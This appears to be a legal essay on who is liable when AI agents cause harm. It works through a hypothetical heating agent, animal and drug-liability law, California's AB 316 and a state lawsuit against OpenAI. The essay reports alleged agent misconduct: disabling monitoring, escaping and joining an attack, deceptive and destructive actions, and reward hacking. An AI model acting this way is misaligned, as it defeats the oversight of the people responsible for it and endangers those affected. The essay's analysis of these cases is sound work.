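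Among the parties behind an AI agent, the deployer is most like a supervisor, because it decides what the agent may access and do. The German rule also covers anyone who takes on supervision by contract, which is roughly what a building-control service does. If a similar rule applied to agents, the resident would have to prove only that the agent had wrongly cut off her heating and that the cold had injured her. The deployer would then have to show that it had supervised the agent properly, for instance by setting and testing a minimum temperature, or that she would have been just as cold even if it had. The deployer could not defend itself by saying that nobody knows why the agent cut off the heating, just as a childminder could not defend a claim for a broken window by saying that nobody knows why the toddler threw the stone.

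But it is hard to say what proper supervision would be. Watching every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out, the technology would become very slow if a human had to review each decision. The paper adds that it is often unclear in advance which decisions are critical. Even sending an email is critical if it leaks a company's secrets. People who oversee automatic systems also come to rely on them and stop checking.

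Restricting what an agent can do is more practical than watching it constantly. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, emphasise that an agent usually acts through application programming interfaces, which determine what requests one program will accept from another. A heating controller, for example, can reject any command to let a flat fall below 16 degrees, whatever the agent's reason for sending it. They think such controls are arguably stronger than anything the law can do to discipline a human agent. If so, courts could fairly expect more of a deployer than of a parent, who has no such control over a child.

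In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration left an internet connection open. This looks very much like the nursery school's open gate, and a court would not need to understand the model to ask who should have checked the configuration.

The manager also has some of a supervisor's duties. He knew, or could easily have found out, that an elderly person lived in the flat, while the deployer may not have known. Similarly, a father who leaves his son with a childminder without mentioning that the boy lights fires can hardly put all the blame on the childminder.

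### The supplier

Zolpidem, a sleeping drug, went on sale in the United States in 1992 as Ambien, and doctors there wrote more than 20 million prescriptions for it in 2006. In *I Did What?*, Daley, McNiel and Binder (2011) describe how reports gradually linked it to driving, cooking and holding conversations at night, which patients could not remember afterwards. Studies after the drug's release found such behaviour in under 1% of cases and a later series found it in 5%, but patients probably underreport it because they do not remember it.

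Sleeping drugs began to carry specific warnings in 2007, at the request of the US drug regulator. *Sleepwalking Used as a Defense in Criminal Cases* (Teacher, 2011) quotes the warning that Ambien's makers were using by 2008. It told patients that they might get out of bed "while not being fully awake" and listed driving first among the things they might then do.

A drug warning protects the maker but weakens the patient's legal position. Teacher argues from prior fault that people who take the drug have a duty to guard against its effects, because those effects are now common knowledge. In *People v Johns*, a California case that Daley and colleagues discuss, a woman who had taken zolpidem and another sedative hit a pedestrian with her car, and prosecutors charged her with vehicular manslaughter. Her doctor testified that he had warned her not to drive. Her lawyers replied that he had a motive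 to lie because she was suing him. Developers and deployers will probably have similar disputes over who warned whom about what an agent might do.

In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who can judge whether the drug suits the patient. The relationship between a developer and a deployer is similar, because the developer knows the model's general tendencies from testing and the deployer knows what the model will be connected to. If the developer had told the deployer that the model sometimes pursued a target at the expense of people's comfort, the deployer would have had a reason to set a minimum temperature. A vague warning that AI can make mistakes would have been much less useful.

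However, neither the resident nor the pedestrian in *Johns* could have protected herself by reading a label. American courts disagree about whether a doctor owes a duty to strangers whom a patient may injure. In *Coombes v Florio* (2007), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a mother's claim against the doctor of a heavily medicated driver who had killed her son. In *Jarmie v Troncale* (2012), Connecticut's highest court rejected a claim by a man hit by the car of a patient whose doctor had failed to warn her against driving. The Massachusetts approach suits AI agents better, because the people an agent can hurt are often not party to any of the contracts and never receive the warnings.

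Anyone suing a supplier must also prove that its product caused the particular harm. In *Gibson v Sanofi-Aventis*, a woman had a car accident within about an hour of taking zolpidem, while wearing curlers and a mud mask and without her glasses. Her experts testified that she had probably been driving in her sleep. The judge excluded their evidence as speculative because they had not used any scientific method to establish that she was asleep, and he gave judgment for the maker without a trial. Everyone accepted that the drug could have such effects, but this did not prove that it had them that night. Someone suing an AI developer would face the same difficulty, though replaying the agent's decision might help.

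Courts used to exempt sellers of alcohol from liability, reasoning that the drinker's choice to drink had caused the harm. In *Rappaport v Nichols* (1959), New Jersey's highest court allowed a widow to sue taverns that had served an 18-year-old before he drove into her husband's car. Many states now have statutes permitting such claims, often only if the customer was under age or visibly drunk. A bartender can see the customer's condition and stop serving, whereas a drug company never sees the patient. A developer that runs the model on its own servers is more like the bartender, at least if it monitors what agents are doing and can cut off a customer. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download is more like a shop that sells wine to take home, and has to consider the risks before it releases the model.

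### The keeper of a dangerous animal

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares a user who lets an agent loose to the keeper of a wild animal, and proposes a law modelled on England's *Animals Act 1971*. The user would be the agent's keeper, and if he knew it was dangerous, for example because it lacked safeguards, he would be strictly liable for the harm it did.

The Act itself is stricter. If an animal belongs to a dangerous species, its keeper is liable whatever he knew about that particular animal. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are either likely to do severe damage unless restrained or likely to do severe damage if they do any. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), which applied a similar rule before the Act, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth with people inside. The judge accepted that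 this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow but held the circus liable because elephants as a class are dangerous. According to a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, the keeper can be liable even if the animal never gets loose. This matters for agents because the heating agent stayed within its permissions.

The keeper of an ordinary animal, such as a dog or horse, is liable only if the danger came from a characteristic that such animals do not normally have, or have only in particular circumstances, and he knew of it. *Mirvahedy v Henley* closely resembles the heating case. One night something that nobody ever identified frightened three horses so badly that they broke out of their field, and one collided with a car on a main road. The Court of Appeal's 2001 judgment, on the case-law database BAILII, records that the owners had not been negligent. They still had to pay, because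 horses are known to bolt when terrified. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 2003 by three votes to two.

A dog owner who has seen no sign of aggression is not strictly liable for the first bite. Similarly, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* concedes that if an AI agent misbehaves rarely and at random, its user may have no way of knowing that it is dangerous. A strict liability rule that requires such knowledge therefore leaves the first victim no better off than a negligence rule would.

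Two things make this problem smaller for agents than for dogs. A dog's bite warns only the people who hear about it, but thousands of agents may run on the same model, so one failure can warn everyone who uses that model. Someone has to publish the failure, though, and the warning becomes less useful when the developer replaces the model with a version that may behave differently. Legislators could also treat some agents like elephants, for which no warning is necessary. Treating all agents this way would be absurd, since many do nothing riskier than book train tickets. The Act's reference to damage that is "likely to be severe" suggests choosing agents by how severe the damage they cause is likely to be. An agent that controls the heating of old people's homes could then count as dangerous because of what it controls, however well it has behaved.

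It is less obvious that the user should be the keeper. Under the Act, a keeper owns the animal or has it in his possession. The manager neither owned the model nor ran it, and he could not have changed its permissions. The deployer is the more natural keeper, and a developer that hosts the model is arguably one too. The Act also provides that anyone who abandons an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it on, a rule that would be useful for agents whose users have vanished. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes a worry that forgotten agents may end up like old satellites, still in orbit long after anyone cares about them.

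According to LawEuro's translation, German law makes the keeper of a pet strictly liable, but the keeper of a domestic animal that serves his trade or livelihood can avoid liability by proving reasonable care. Most deployed agents are used in business, so under the German rule their keepers would be in almost the same position as a child's supervisor, and the resident would lose if the deployer had been careful. It is hard to see why making money from a dangerous thing should reduce the duty to pay for the damage it does.

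### Paying without blame

In civil law, the impaired person often still has to pay damages. Erma Veith was driving in Wisconsin when she came to believe that God had taken hold of her steering wheel. She accelerated, believing her car could fly, and hit a truck. In *Breunig v American Family* (1970), Wisconsin's highest court held that insanity is generally no defence to a negligence claim. It made an exception for someone struck by a delusion without warning, but the jury could find that Veith had had warning from earlier episodes, and the truck driver won.

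In the English case *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with paranoid schizophrenia went to his nephew's home, poured petrol over himself and set it alight. He died, and the nephew suffered serious burns trying to save him. The Court of Appeal held that the uncle had been negligent, because the law holds everyone to the standard of a reasonable person and illness helps a defendant only if it removes his responsibility entirely. Few people would say that the uncle deserved blame, but his household insurer had to pay.

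The Wisconsin court gave three reasons for this approach. When one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one who caused it. Liability gives relatives who hope to inherit an ill person's money a reason to keep him under control. It also discourages defendants from pretending to be insane. German law starts from the opposite principle but reaches a similar result. It does not hold young children or severely disturbed people responsible, but if the victim cannot recover from a supervisor, the person who caused the harm must still pay as much as fairness requires, as long as he keeps enough to live on.

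None of this helps the resident, because an agent has no money. The German scheme can excuse a careful supervisor partly because the child or the ill person may have assets to compensate the victim. With an agent, nobody else can pay, so the resident bears her own loss whenever the deployer proves that it was careful. Anyone who borrows the supervisor's defences for agents should therefore find another source of compensation.

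*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a proposed kind of company, an "A-corp", that would group a user's agents together, enter contracts for them and hold the money to pay their fines. This could help victims when agents copy themselves or disappear. But the people who set up the company would have to fund it, and they would have a strong incentive to put in as little as possible. An insurer paid in both *Breunig* and *Dunnage*, and a duty to insure would protect the resident more directly than an A-corp.

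### Who made the agent that way?

A developer designs an agent, but nobody in these human cases designed the impaired person's mind. Parents influence a child, but they do not choose his temperament from a range of options. The maker of zolpidem designed the drug but not the mind of the driver who took it. Courts take the child or the patient as given and ask how others dealt with him.

A developer trains an AI agent's dispositions directly. Desai and Riedl stress that AI agents are fundamentally software, and they recommend using the law of human agents as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, rather than applying its rules directly. Engineers can prevent these harms partly by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Unlike a parent raising a child, Anthropic could choose between two trained versions of Mythos 5 before releasing one.

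The comparison with animals has the same weakness. A breeder can select for aggression over many generations, but he stops being a dog's keeper under the *Animals Act 1971* once he has sold it and handed it over. A developer that sold its model outright could likewise argue that it was no longer the keeper. If that argument succeeded, the rule that is strictest on whoever runs the agent would do the least to hold the developer liable for making it dangerous.

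Developers can fairly reply that they do not choose every disposition either. Reinforcement learning produces habits that nobody wanted, and perhaps nobody at the heating agent's developer imagined that it would leave a resident cold to lower the bill. A developer is therefore less like an engineer who designs every part of a machine, but it still differs from a parent because it chose the training tasks and tests and decided that the results were good enough to sell. The law of defective products deals directly with how a maker designed a product, so it is a better basis for judging those choices than the law on harm done by children.

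## Can developers, deployers or users plead that they could not know or control what the agent would do?

Nobody at the developer wanted the heating agent to leave a resident cold, and the deployer and the manager will probably say that they did not want this either. They may add that they could not have known what the agent would do, or could not have stopped it. People who plead this are claiming that their own capacity was impaired, like a driver who blacks out at the wheel, and that the agent's opacity was the cause.

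Ignorance and lack of control are separate pleas, and a defendant may have only one of them. Suppose the manager received an alert at midnight that the flat was down to nine degrees, but the service gave him no way to override the agent. He could plead lack of control, but not ignorance. The deployer could plead only ignorance if it never thought about cold weather but could have set a minimum temperature in a few minutes.

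Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, accept that ignorance can be an excuse. They start from Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain was in charge and his drinking caused the wreck, but he might still not be responsible if he drank because of extreme clinical anxiety. They add that a person can also lack the capacity for responsibility because they have no access to the relevant information. A captain who left the charts in a drawer could not use this excuse, because he had access to them.

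### What each party could know and do

The developer knows more about the model than the deployer or user does, but less about the flat. It cannot list everything the model will do, but it can measure the model's tendencies. For example, it could put the model in charge of a simulated building, tell it to save money and count how often the model leaves a room too cold. The developer has little control over what happens in a particular building, though it may be able to withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

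The deployer has the weakest plea. It gave the agent the power to turn off the heating, and it could have set a minimum temperature without understanding the model.

The manager has the strongest case for pleading ignorance about the model, because he never saw the developer's tests or the deployer's standing instructions. But he worded the task, and he probably knew that an elderly person lived in the flat. Whether he could have stopped the agent depends on what the service showed him and what it let him change.

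### Connecting an unpredictable agent

These pleas are most persuasive when applied to the moment the agent cut off the heating, but courts also consider earlier decisions. Emil Decina could not tell when he would have a seizure, but he knew he might have one and chose to drive. A deployer that says "nobody can predict what these models will do" makes a similar admission if it knew this before it connected the model to the boilers.

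Decina's epilepsy would have endangered nobody if he had not driven. Similarly, an agent that can only suggest recipes may be just as unpredictable as the heating agent, but nobody would call it reckless to use one. An agent's unpredictability is dangerous only if the agent can reach things that can hurt people, and the deployer usually decides what it can reach. The developer of a general-purpose model does not choose each connection, but it knows that some customers will connect the model to such things. Its earlier fault, if there was one, would be releasing the model without adequate tests or warnings.

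The dissenting judge in Decina's case objected that such a driver commits an offence whenever he drives. A deployer could raise a similar objection, but this reasoning does not make every use of an AI agent careless, because carelessness depends on how likely and serious the harm is and how burdensome it would be to prevent. Many countries let people with epilepsy drive once they have gone long enough without a seizure. A deployer could likewise point to months of safe operation in occupied buildings, though this record would be weaker evidence once the developer had replaced the model.

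A deployer's defence also depends on what it had reason to expect. Hardie, who started a fire after taking old Valium tablets, had a better defence than a drunk person would because people do not expect a sedative to have that effect. A deployer would have a similar defence if it had read a careful test report showing that the model kept rooms warm, but not if it had never asked for a report.

People can also lose control through their own earlier choices. A firm may run hundreds of agents at once, each acting too fast for anyone to follow, and then say truthfully that nobody could have intervened. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's complaint cites two of OpenAI's own disclosures. One was that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The other was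 a finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI published both after the July attack, so they prove little about what it knew at the time, but they would make it much harder for the company to plead surprise if it lost control of its agents again.

### This act, or an act of this kind?

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would turn off the heating in that flat on that night. If the law required such precise foresight, the developer, deployer and user would all escape liability, but so would almost every careless driver, because drivers do not know whom they will hit.

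A broader description is that an agent told to save money on heating leaves somebody dangerously cold. The deployer should have foreseen this, and so should the manager if he knew the agent could turn the heating off completely. The developer may never have thought about heating, but it could have foreseen the slightly more general problem that an agent will sometimes pursue its target at the expense of things nobody mentioned.

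Engineers have known about this problem for years. *AB 316* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, retells a famous example. An AI system trained on a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race.

The broadest description of the harm is that an AI agent harmed somebody. Everyone can foresee that, so a court that used this description would find every harm by an agent foreseeable, which would come close to strict liability. There may be good reasons for strict liability, but lawmakers should adopt it openly instead of stretching the word "foreseeable".

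Judges have long struggled to choose between such descriptions. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held that the boy could recover damages because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child.

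The Court of Appeal took a narrower view in *Doughty v Turner* (1964). A worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. The injured man lost because the court held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, since in both cases the injured person could argue that burns were foreseeable and the defendant could argue that the way they happened was not.

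The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), a later analysis of the same bill, applies the broader approach to a hypothetical case. A company skips recommended safety checks on its navigation software for autonomous vehicles and sells it without properly testing how it responds to construction zones. A vehicle using the software then reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. The analysis treats the injury as foreseeable, even if the company did not foresee that the vehicle would accelerate, because navigation software has to cope with common conditions such as road closures.

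A sensible way to choose the description is to ask what the missing precaution was for. A minimum temperature exists to stop people getting too cold. If the deployer carelessly failed to set one and a resident got too cold, the harm was of the kind the deployer should have guarded against. But if the agent had emailed the resident's medical details to a stranger, the missing temperature limit would be irrelevant, and the resident would have to identify another precaution that the deployer had neglected.

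The same approach gives the manager a narrower duty. He could have written "but keep every flat warm" to prevent this very harm. Whether a reasonable manager would have thought to add those words depends on what the deployer had told him. If the sales material promised that the service would never let a flat become too cold, he had little reason to add them.

### Choosing not to know

Some defendants do not know what an agent might do because they took care not to find out. The US Supreme Court considered this kind of ignorance in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court treated the company as if it had known about the rival's patent. Under the court's test, a defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and must have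 taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

A deployer would be in a similar position if its engineers warned that the agent would probably leave some flats too cold and a director cancelled the winter test to avoid a written record. The director's motive would matter most in a prosecution for a crime that requires knowledge. In an ordinary negligence claim, the resident would not have to prove that the deployer avoided the truth, because the deployer is liable for what it should have known.

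The rule that people are judged by what they should have known also weakens developers' incentive not to test their models. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes the results gives claimants evidence against it, as OpenAI's disclosures show. If only actual knowledge counted, the developer would do better not to test. Some of that incentive remains, because a judge or jury may judge a developer more harshly for ignoring a warning than for never having had one.

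However, not all ignorance is deliberate. Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights that it will neglect a cold tenant, so a deployer that does not examine them is not deliberately avoiding that knowledge. It is fair to judge the defendant by what it could have found out with reasonable effort. Simulating a few cold nights would probably have revealed more about the heating agent's behavior than any amount of study of the model's internal workings.

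Rubel and colleagues describe a related wrong they call "agency laundering", which means hiding one's own responsibility behind a process, a person or a machine. In their example, a university department head wants to abolish a subject but fears angering its teachers. The head appoints a committee whose members all want to abolish it, then tells the teachers that the committee decided.

Their definition of laundering has five conditions. A person is morally responsible for some matter, and arranges for something else to play a part in causing what happens. The person suggests that this other thing has a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability. That suggestion obscures how far the person caused the result, and as a result the person fails to account properly for what they were responsible for. The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A head who appoints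 a full committee out of a commitment to democratic government has not laundered anything, even if the head can guess how it will vote, because the decision the head has to explain is the appointment itself.

Rubel and colleagues regard Facebook's response to a 2017 investigation as a clear case. Journalists had found that the company's automated system let them aim advertisements at people in openly anti-Semitic categories and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users had typed into their profiles.

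An opaque agent is well suited to this purpose because nobody can prove what its reasons were. Suppose the manager wanted the elderly tenant to leave, and told the agent to save money in whichever flats used the most heat, knowing that hers was one of them. If he then told her family that a neutral system had made the decision, he would be laundering his agency. The manager in the original example is not doing this if he says that the system cut off the heating and explains frankly why he used it and what he asked it to do. The concept of agency laundering is more useful for exposing evasion than for deciding who was responsible, because its first condition assumes that somebody was.

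### Replacing a caretaker with an agent

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that replacing a person with an AI should not lower one's duty of care. If the owners of the block employed a caretaker who carelessly turned off the heating in an occupied flat, they would have to pay under vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If an agent did the same thing, the owners could say that software cannot be careless, so there was no wrong for them to pay for. If that argument succeeded, replacing the caretaker with an agent would save the owners the caretaker's wages and also free them from liability.

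Schneier (2026) similarly asks in *AI and Liability* why a company would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI systems were cheaper and the company were not responsible for their mistakes. This is a strong argument against a lower standard, which would reward companies for using agents even where people did the job more safely.

On this view, a court would ask what a careful caretaker would have done and hold the owners to that standard. The owners would be liable when an agent fell short of it, even if, as they might argue, agents are safer than caretakers on average. A surgeon with an excellent record is likewise still liable for one careless operation. The agent's good record should mean that the owners have to pay less often.

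The argument also limits what courts can demand of users. If the owners had hired an independent heating firm instead of employing a caretaker, they would not usually have been liable for the firm's carelessness, as long as they had chosen it sensibly. The manager could say that a building-control service is more like an outside firm than an employee. If so, using the service should neither lower nor raise his duty of care. The deployer, which sells the service, would then be in the heating firm's position and would have to meet the standard of a competent firm.

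### A law against blaming the machine

California has barred one version of the plea by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not assert as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

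The defence that legislators had in mind concerns causation. If a careless act sets off a chain of events and an independent force intervenes, a court may decide that the careless person did not legally cause the harm. According to the California Legislature's analysis, defendants might have argued that an AI system's own decision was such a force. Nobody had tested the argument in court, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a theoretical defence that would probably fail anyway.

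Under the statute, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence that someone else was at fault. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. Senators added the wording that protects such evidence on 2 September 2025.

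The amendment still leaves room for much of the plea. A deployer in California cannot argue that it is not liable because the agent acted by itself, but it may still be able to make the legally different argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and it could support both arguments with the same facts. The California Legislature's analysis says the bill "seeks to foreclose" the claim that AI acted unforeseeably, yet it also lists foreseeability among the matters on which defendants may still bring evidence. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile these statements. The statute will have achieved very little if they ask whether anyone could have predicted the exact act. If they instead describe the harm broadly, as the navigation example does, the remaining defence will seldom help a careless company.

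The statute does not make anybody liable either. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) notes that claimants must still prove every element of their case. The resident would still have to show that someone was careless, unless her claim did not require it. TechNet's warning that the bill would impose strict liability was therefore wrong, at least about the final version.

### Air Canada and Google

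The supporters of AB 316 relied heavily on *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to travel to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's rules required him to apply before he travelled. It refused his claim and argued that he should have followed a link to the correct policy.

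British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. In a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The words "separate legal entity" are the tribunal's description of the airline's argument, though later accounts often attribute them to the airline.

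The decision is sensible, but it does not settle much about agents. The tribunal deals with small claims, and the airline had published a wrong statement about its own fares on its own website. The airline could easily have checked what its chatbot was telling customers about refunds. Checking is harder for a deployer whose agent can take thousands of different actions in somebody else's building.

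In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. Schneier reports that the court refused to accept that "users can check for themselves" or that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling may not be final, but Schneier says it could be devastating for the product if it holds.

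Google's argument about users is a plea about control, because it implies that the reader could have prevented the harm most easily. The argument might be fair if the only person at risk has read a clear warning. It fails when a summary falsely accuses someone of a crime, because that person cannot make every other reader check the claim. It also fails for the resident in the heating case, who could not have reviewed the agent's commands.

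Schneier also cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's summaries. Google could not have predicted which summaries would be wrong, just as the deployer could not have predicted which flat would go cold. But a company that knows its product is wrong that often can hardly claim that a mistake was unforeseeable.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack tests the plea more directly. The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of rogue machines and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

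The complaint treats the models' unpredictability as a reason to blame OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably" and can take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, but deliberately removed safeguards while testing them. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The difference between ignoring and missing the signs matters because a company that ignored them knew of the danger, while one that missed them can plead ignorance but will have to explain why its monitoring was so poor.

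California can make its case against OpenAI without proving why any agent joined the attack. It is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and says that OpenAI's assurances about safety were misleading. It also claims public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains as interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The state wants orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution and the surrender of profits.

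Xinhua also reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If many of the 80 came before July, they would be powerful evidence of prior fault. Incidents after the attack cannot show what OpenAI should have expected beforehand, but they may help the state argue that the danger continues.

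OpenAI has not publicly argued that it could not have known. Boone quotes a spokesman as saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if every laboratory had identified the problem before July, the attack was easier to foresee. Following common practice also does not by itself defeat a claim of carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio to receive storm warnings, although most tugs did not carry one.

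The case is at an early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the state filed its complaint, mentions no court ruling or formal reply from OpenAI.

### When the plea should succeed

Sometimes a person could not have predicted or controlled what an agent did. In *Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) ask how a user can understand an agent's choices when even its developers may not. They draw on Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system may take the blame when it fails, even if they had little real control over it, and this protects the company that built it. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test crash is a possible example.

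The manager could easily end up in this position. His name is on the instruction, the resident knows him, and his request can be read out in court. The evidence of the developer's part in the harm is in training records that few people could interpret. AB 316 does not protect the manager, because it covers those who used AI as well as those who made it. He would have to rely on the defences still available to him, that he could not have foreseen the harm or that others were more at fault.

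The strength of his excuse should depend on what he knew and what he could change. Suppose the deployer had assured him that no flat could fall below 16 degrees, and had given him no way to check the temperatures or override the agent. If he had no reason to doubt this, he should have a full excuse, because he reasonably relied on the people who had control. Suppose instead that the service sent him an alert and he ignored it for six hours. The model's opacity would then be irrelevant, because he could have turned the heating back on without knowing why the flat was cold.

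The harder cases are in between. Perhaps the manager had received a general warning that the agent could make mistakes, and could have set a minimum temperature in a menu that the deployer never pointed out to him. A careful manager might have found the setting, but many would not. The English defence of diminished responsibility is a useful model here because it gives a court an option between full blame and none. The defence itself would not cover the manager, who has no medical condition. But Brink's account of fair opportunity includes a person's circumstances as well as their abilities, and a badly designed service can leave a competent person with little chance to prevent harm.

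English and American civil courts can reach a similar result without a new excuse by giving a defendant who was only slightly at fault a smaller share of the loss. A criminal judge can usually take the manager's limited control into account when sentencing. Neither approach would help him if the court considered only the instruction he typed and not what the deployer had let him see.

Companies can sometimes deserve the excuse too. A small deployer may have relied on a developer's test results that turned out to be false. A developer may have published a model for download, and a stranger may then have removed its safeguards and connected it to a hospital's equipment against the developer's advice. Or an agent may fail in a way that nobody in the field had seen or had reason to test for. In that case the developer would have a good defence against the first victim's claim of carelessness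 if its tests had been thorough by the standards of the time. Its defence would be much weaker against a second victim if it learned of the failure in March and an agent running on the same unchanged model harmed that person in the same way in April.

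## Who pays when the cause inside the agent cannot be proved?

To recover her $900,000 in negligence, the resident must prove carelessness and causation, and both may depend on events inside a model that nobody can explain. Claimants had similar trouble long before AI, for instance when they were unconscious when they were injured or when two people had fired guns at once. Judges developed several ways to fill in the missing proof, some for carelessness and others for causation, and the resident may need both kinds.

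### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper window of a dealer's premises in Liverpool and hit a man in the street, who could not say how it fell. The court held that he did not have to, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. The dealer, it held, had to show otherwise. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

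The accident must be of a kind that seldom happens when people take care, and the evidence must point to the defendant as the careless person. Courts traditionally checked the second point by asking whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the damage. In most American states, a jury may then find the defendant careless without further evidence, though it does not have to. The defendant can argue that it took proper care, or offer a likely explanation that involves no carelessness.

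The resident's claim against the deployer is quite close to the barrel case. A heating service with a working minimum temperature does not normally leave an old woman freezing, so her injury suggests that the deployer never set a minimum or never tested it. She would need some evidence against other explanations, such as a manager having switched the minimum off. The agent's opacity would hurt the deployer, because a company that does not know why its agent acted cannot offer an innocent explanation and would have to rely on proof of its precautions.

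The inference of carelessness is weaker against the developer. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that any AI system used often enough will make errors, and that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A model's mistake is therefore poorer evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. Exclusive control is also hard to show, because the deployer wrote the standing instructions and the manager worded the task.

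Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants American courts to adapt the doctrine to AI developers. He thinks control is a poor test for developers and prefers a newer version in which courts consider whether negligence by people in the defendant's position ordinarily causes accidents of that type. He would add a "behavioral malfunction" rule, under which a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

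Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction. Under one, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This would not help the resident much. Whether a caretaker committed a crime by turning off her heating would depend on what he knew and intended, and nobody can establish the equivalent for the agent. Another definition covers behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. This suits her case much better, because people expect a heating service not to endanger the occupants, and a court can apply the definition without knowing the agent's reasons.

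The rule would mainly save claimants money. Ramakrishnan expects that people hurt by an egregious malfunction could usually find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the cost and uncertainty of finding it reduce the settlements they can get and may stop them from suing. Expert witnesses are also hard to find. Many specialists outside the big AI companies used to work for them and may still own shares in them, and independent testers depend on the companies for access to models.

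One objection is that lawsuits expose corporate misconduct because claimants have to investigate it. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He adds that claimants will investigate anyway, because proof of bad conduct increases damages, and points to the families suing OpenAI over suicides, who allege that it rushed its safety testing. The first reply is stronger, because the OpenAI cases involve deaths and national publicity, and a lawyer with a $900,000 claim about a cold flat might well stop investigating once the malfunction rule had got the case to a jury.

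### Several people in charge

Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with a pain in his shoulder, which later became partly paralysed. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or how. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court held that everyone who had been in charge of his body, or of the equipment that might have injured it, could be required to explain their conduct. At the retrial, the defendants who had attended him each testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge found against all of them, and an appeal court agreed.

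The resident is in a similar position. She did nothing to cause the harm, she could not watch it happen, and the developer, deployer and manager hold nearly all the evidence. If a court followed *Ybarra*, she could sue all three, and they would have to explain what each had done.

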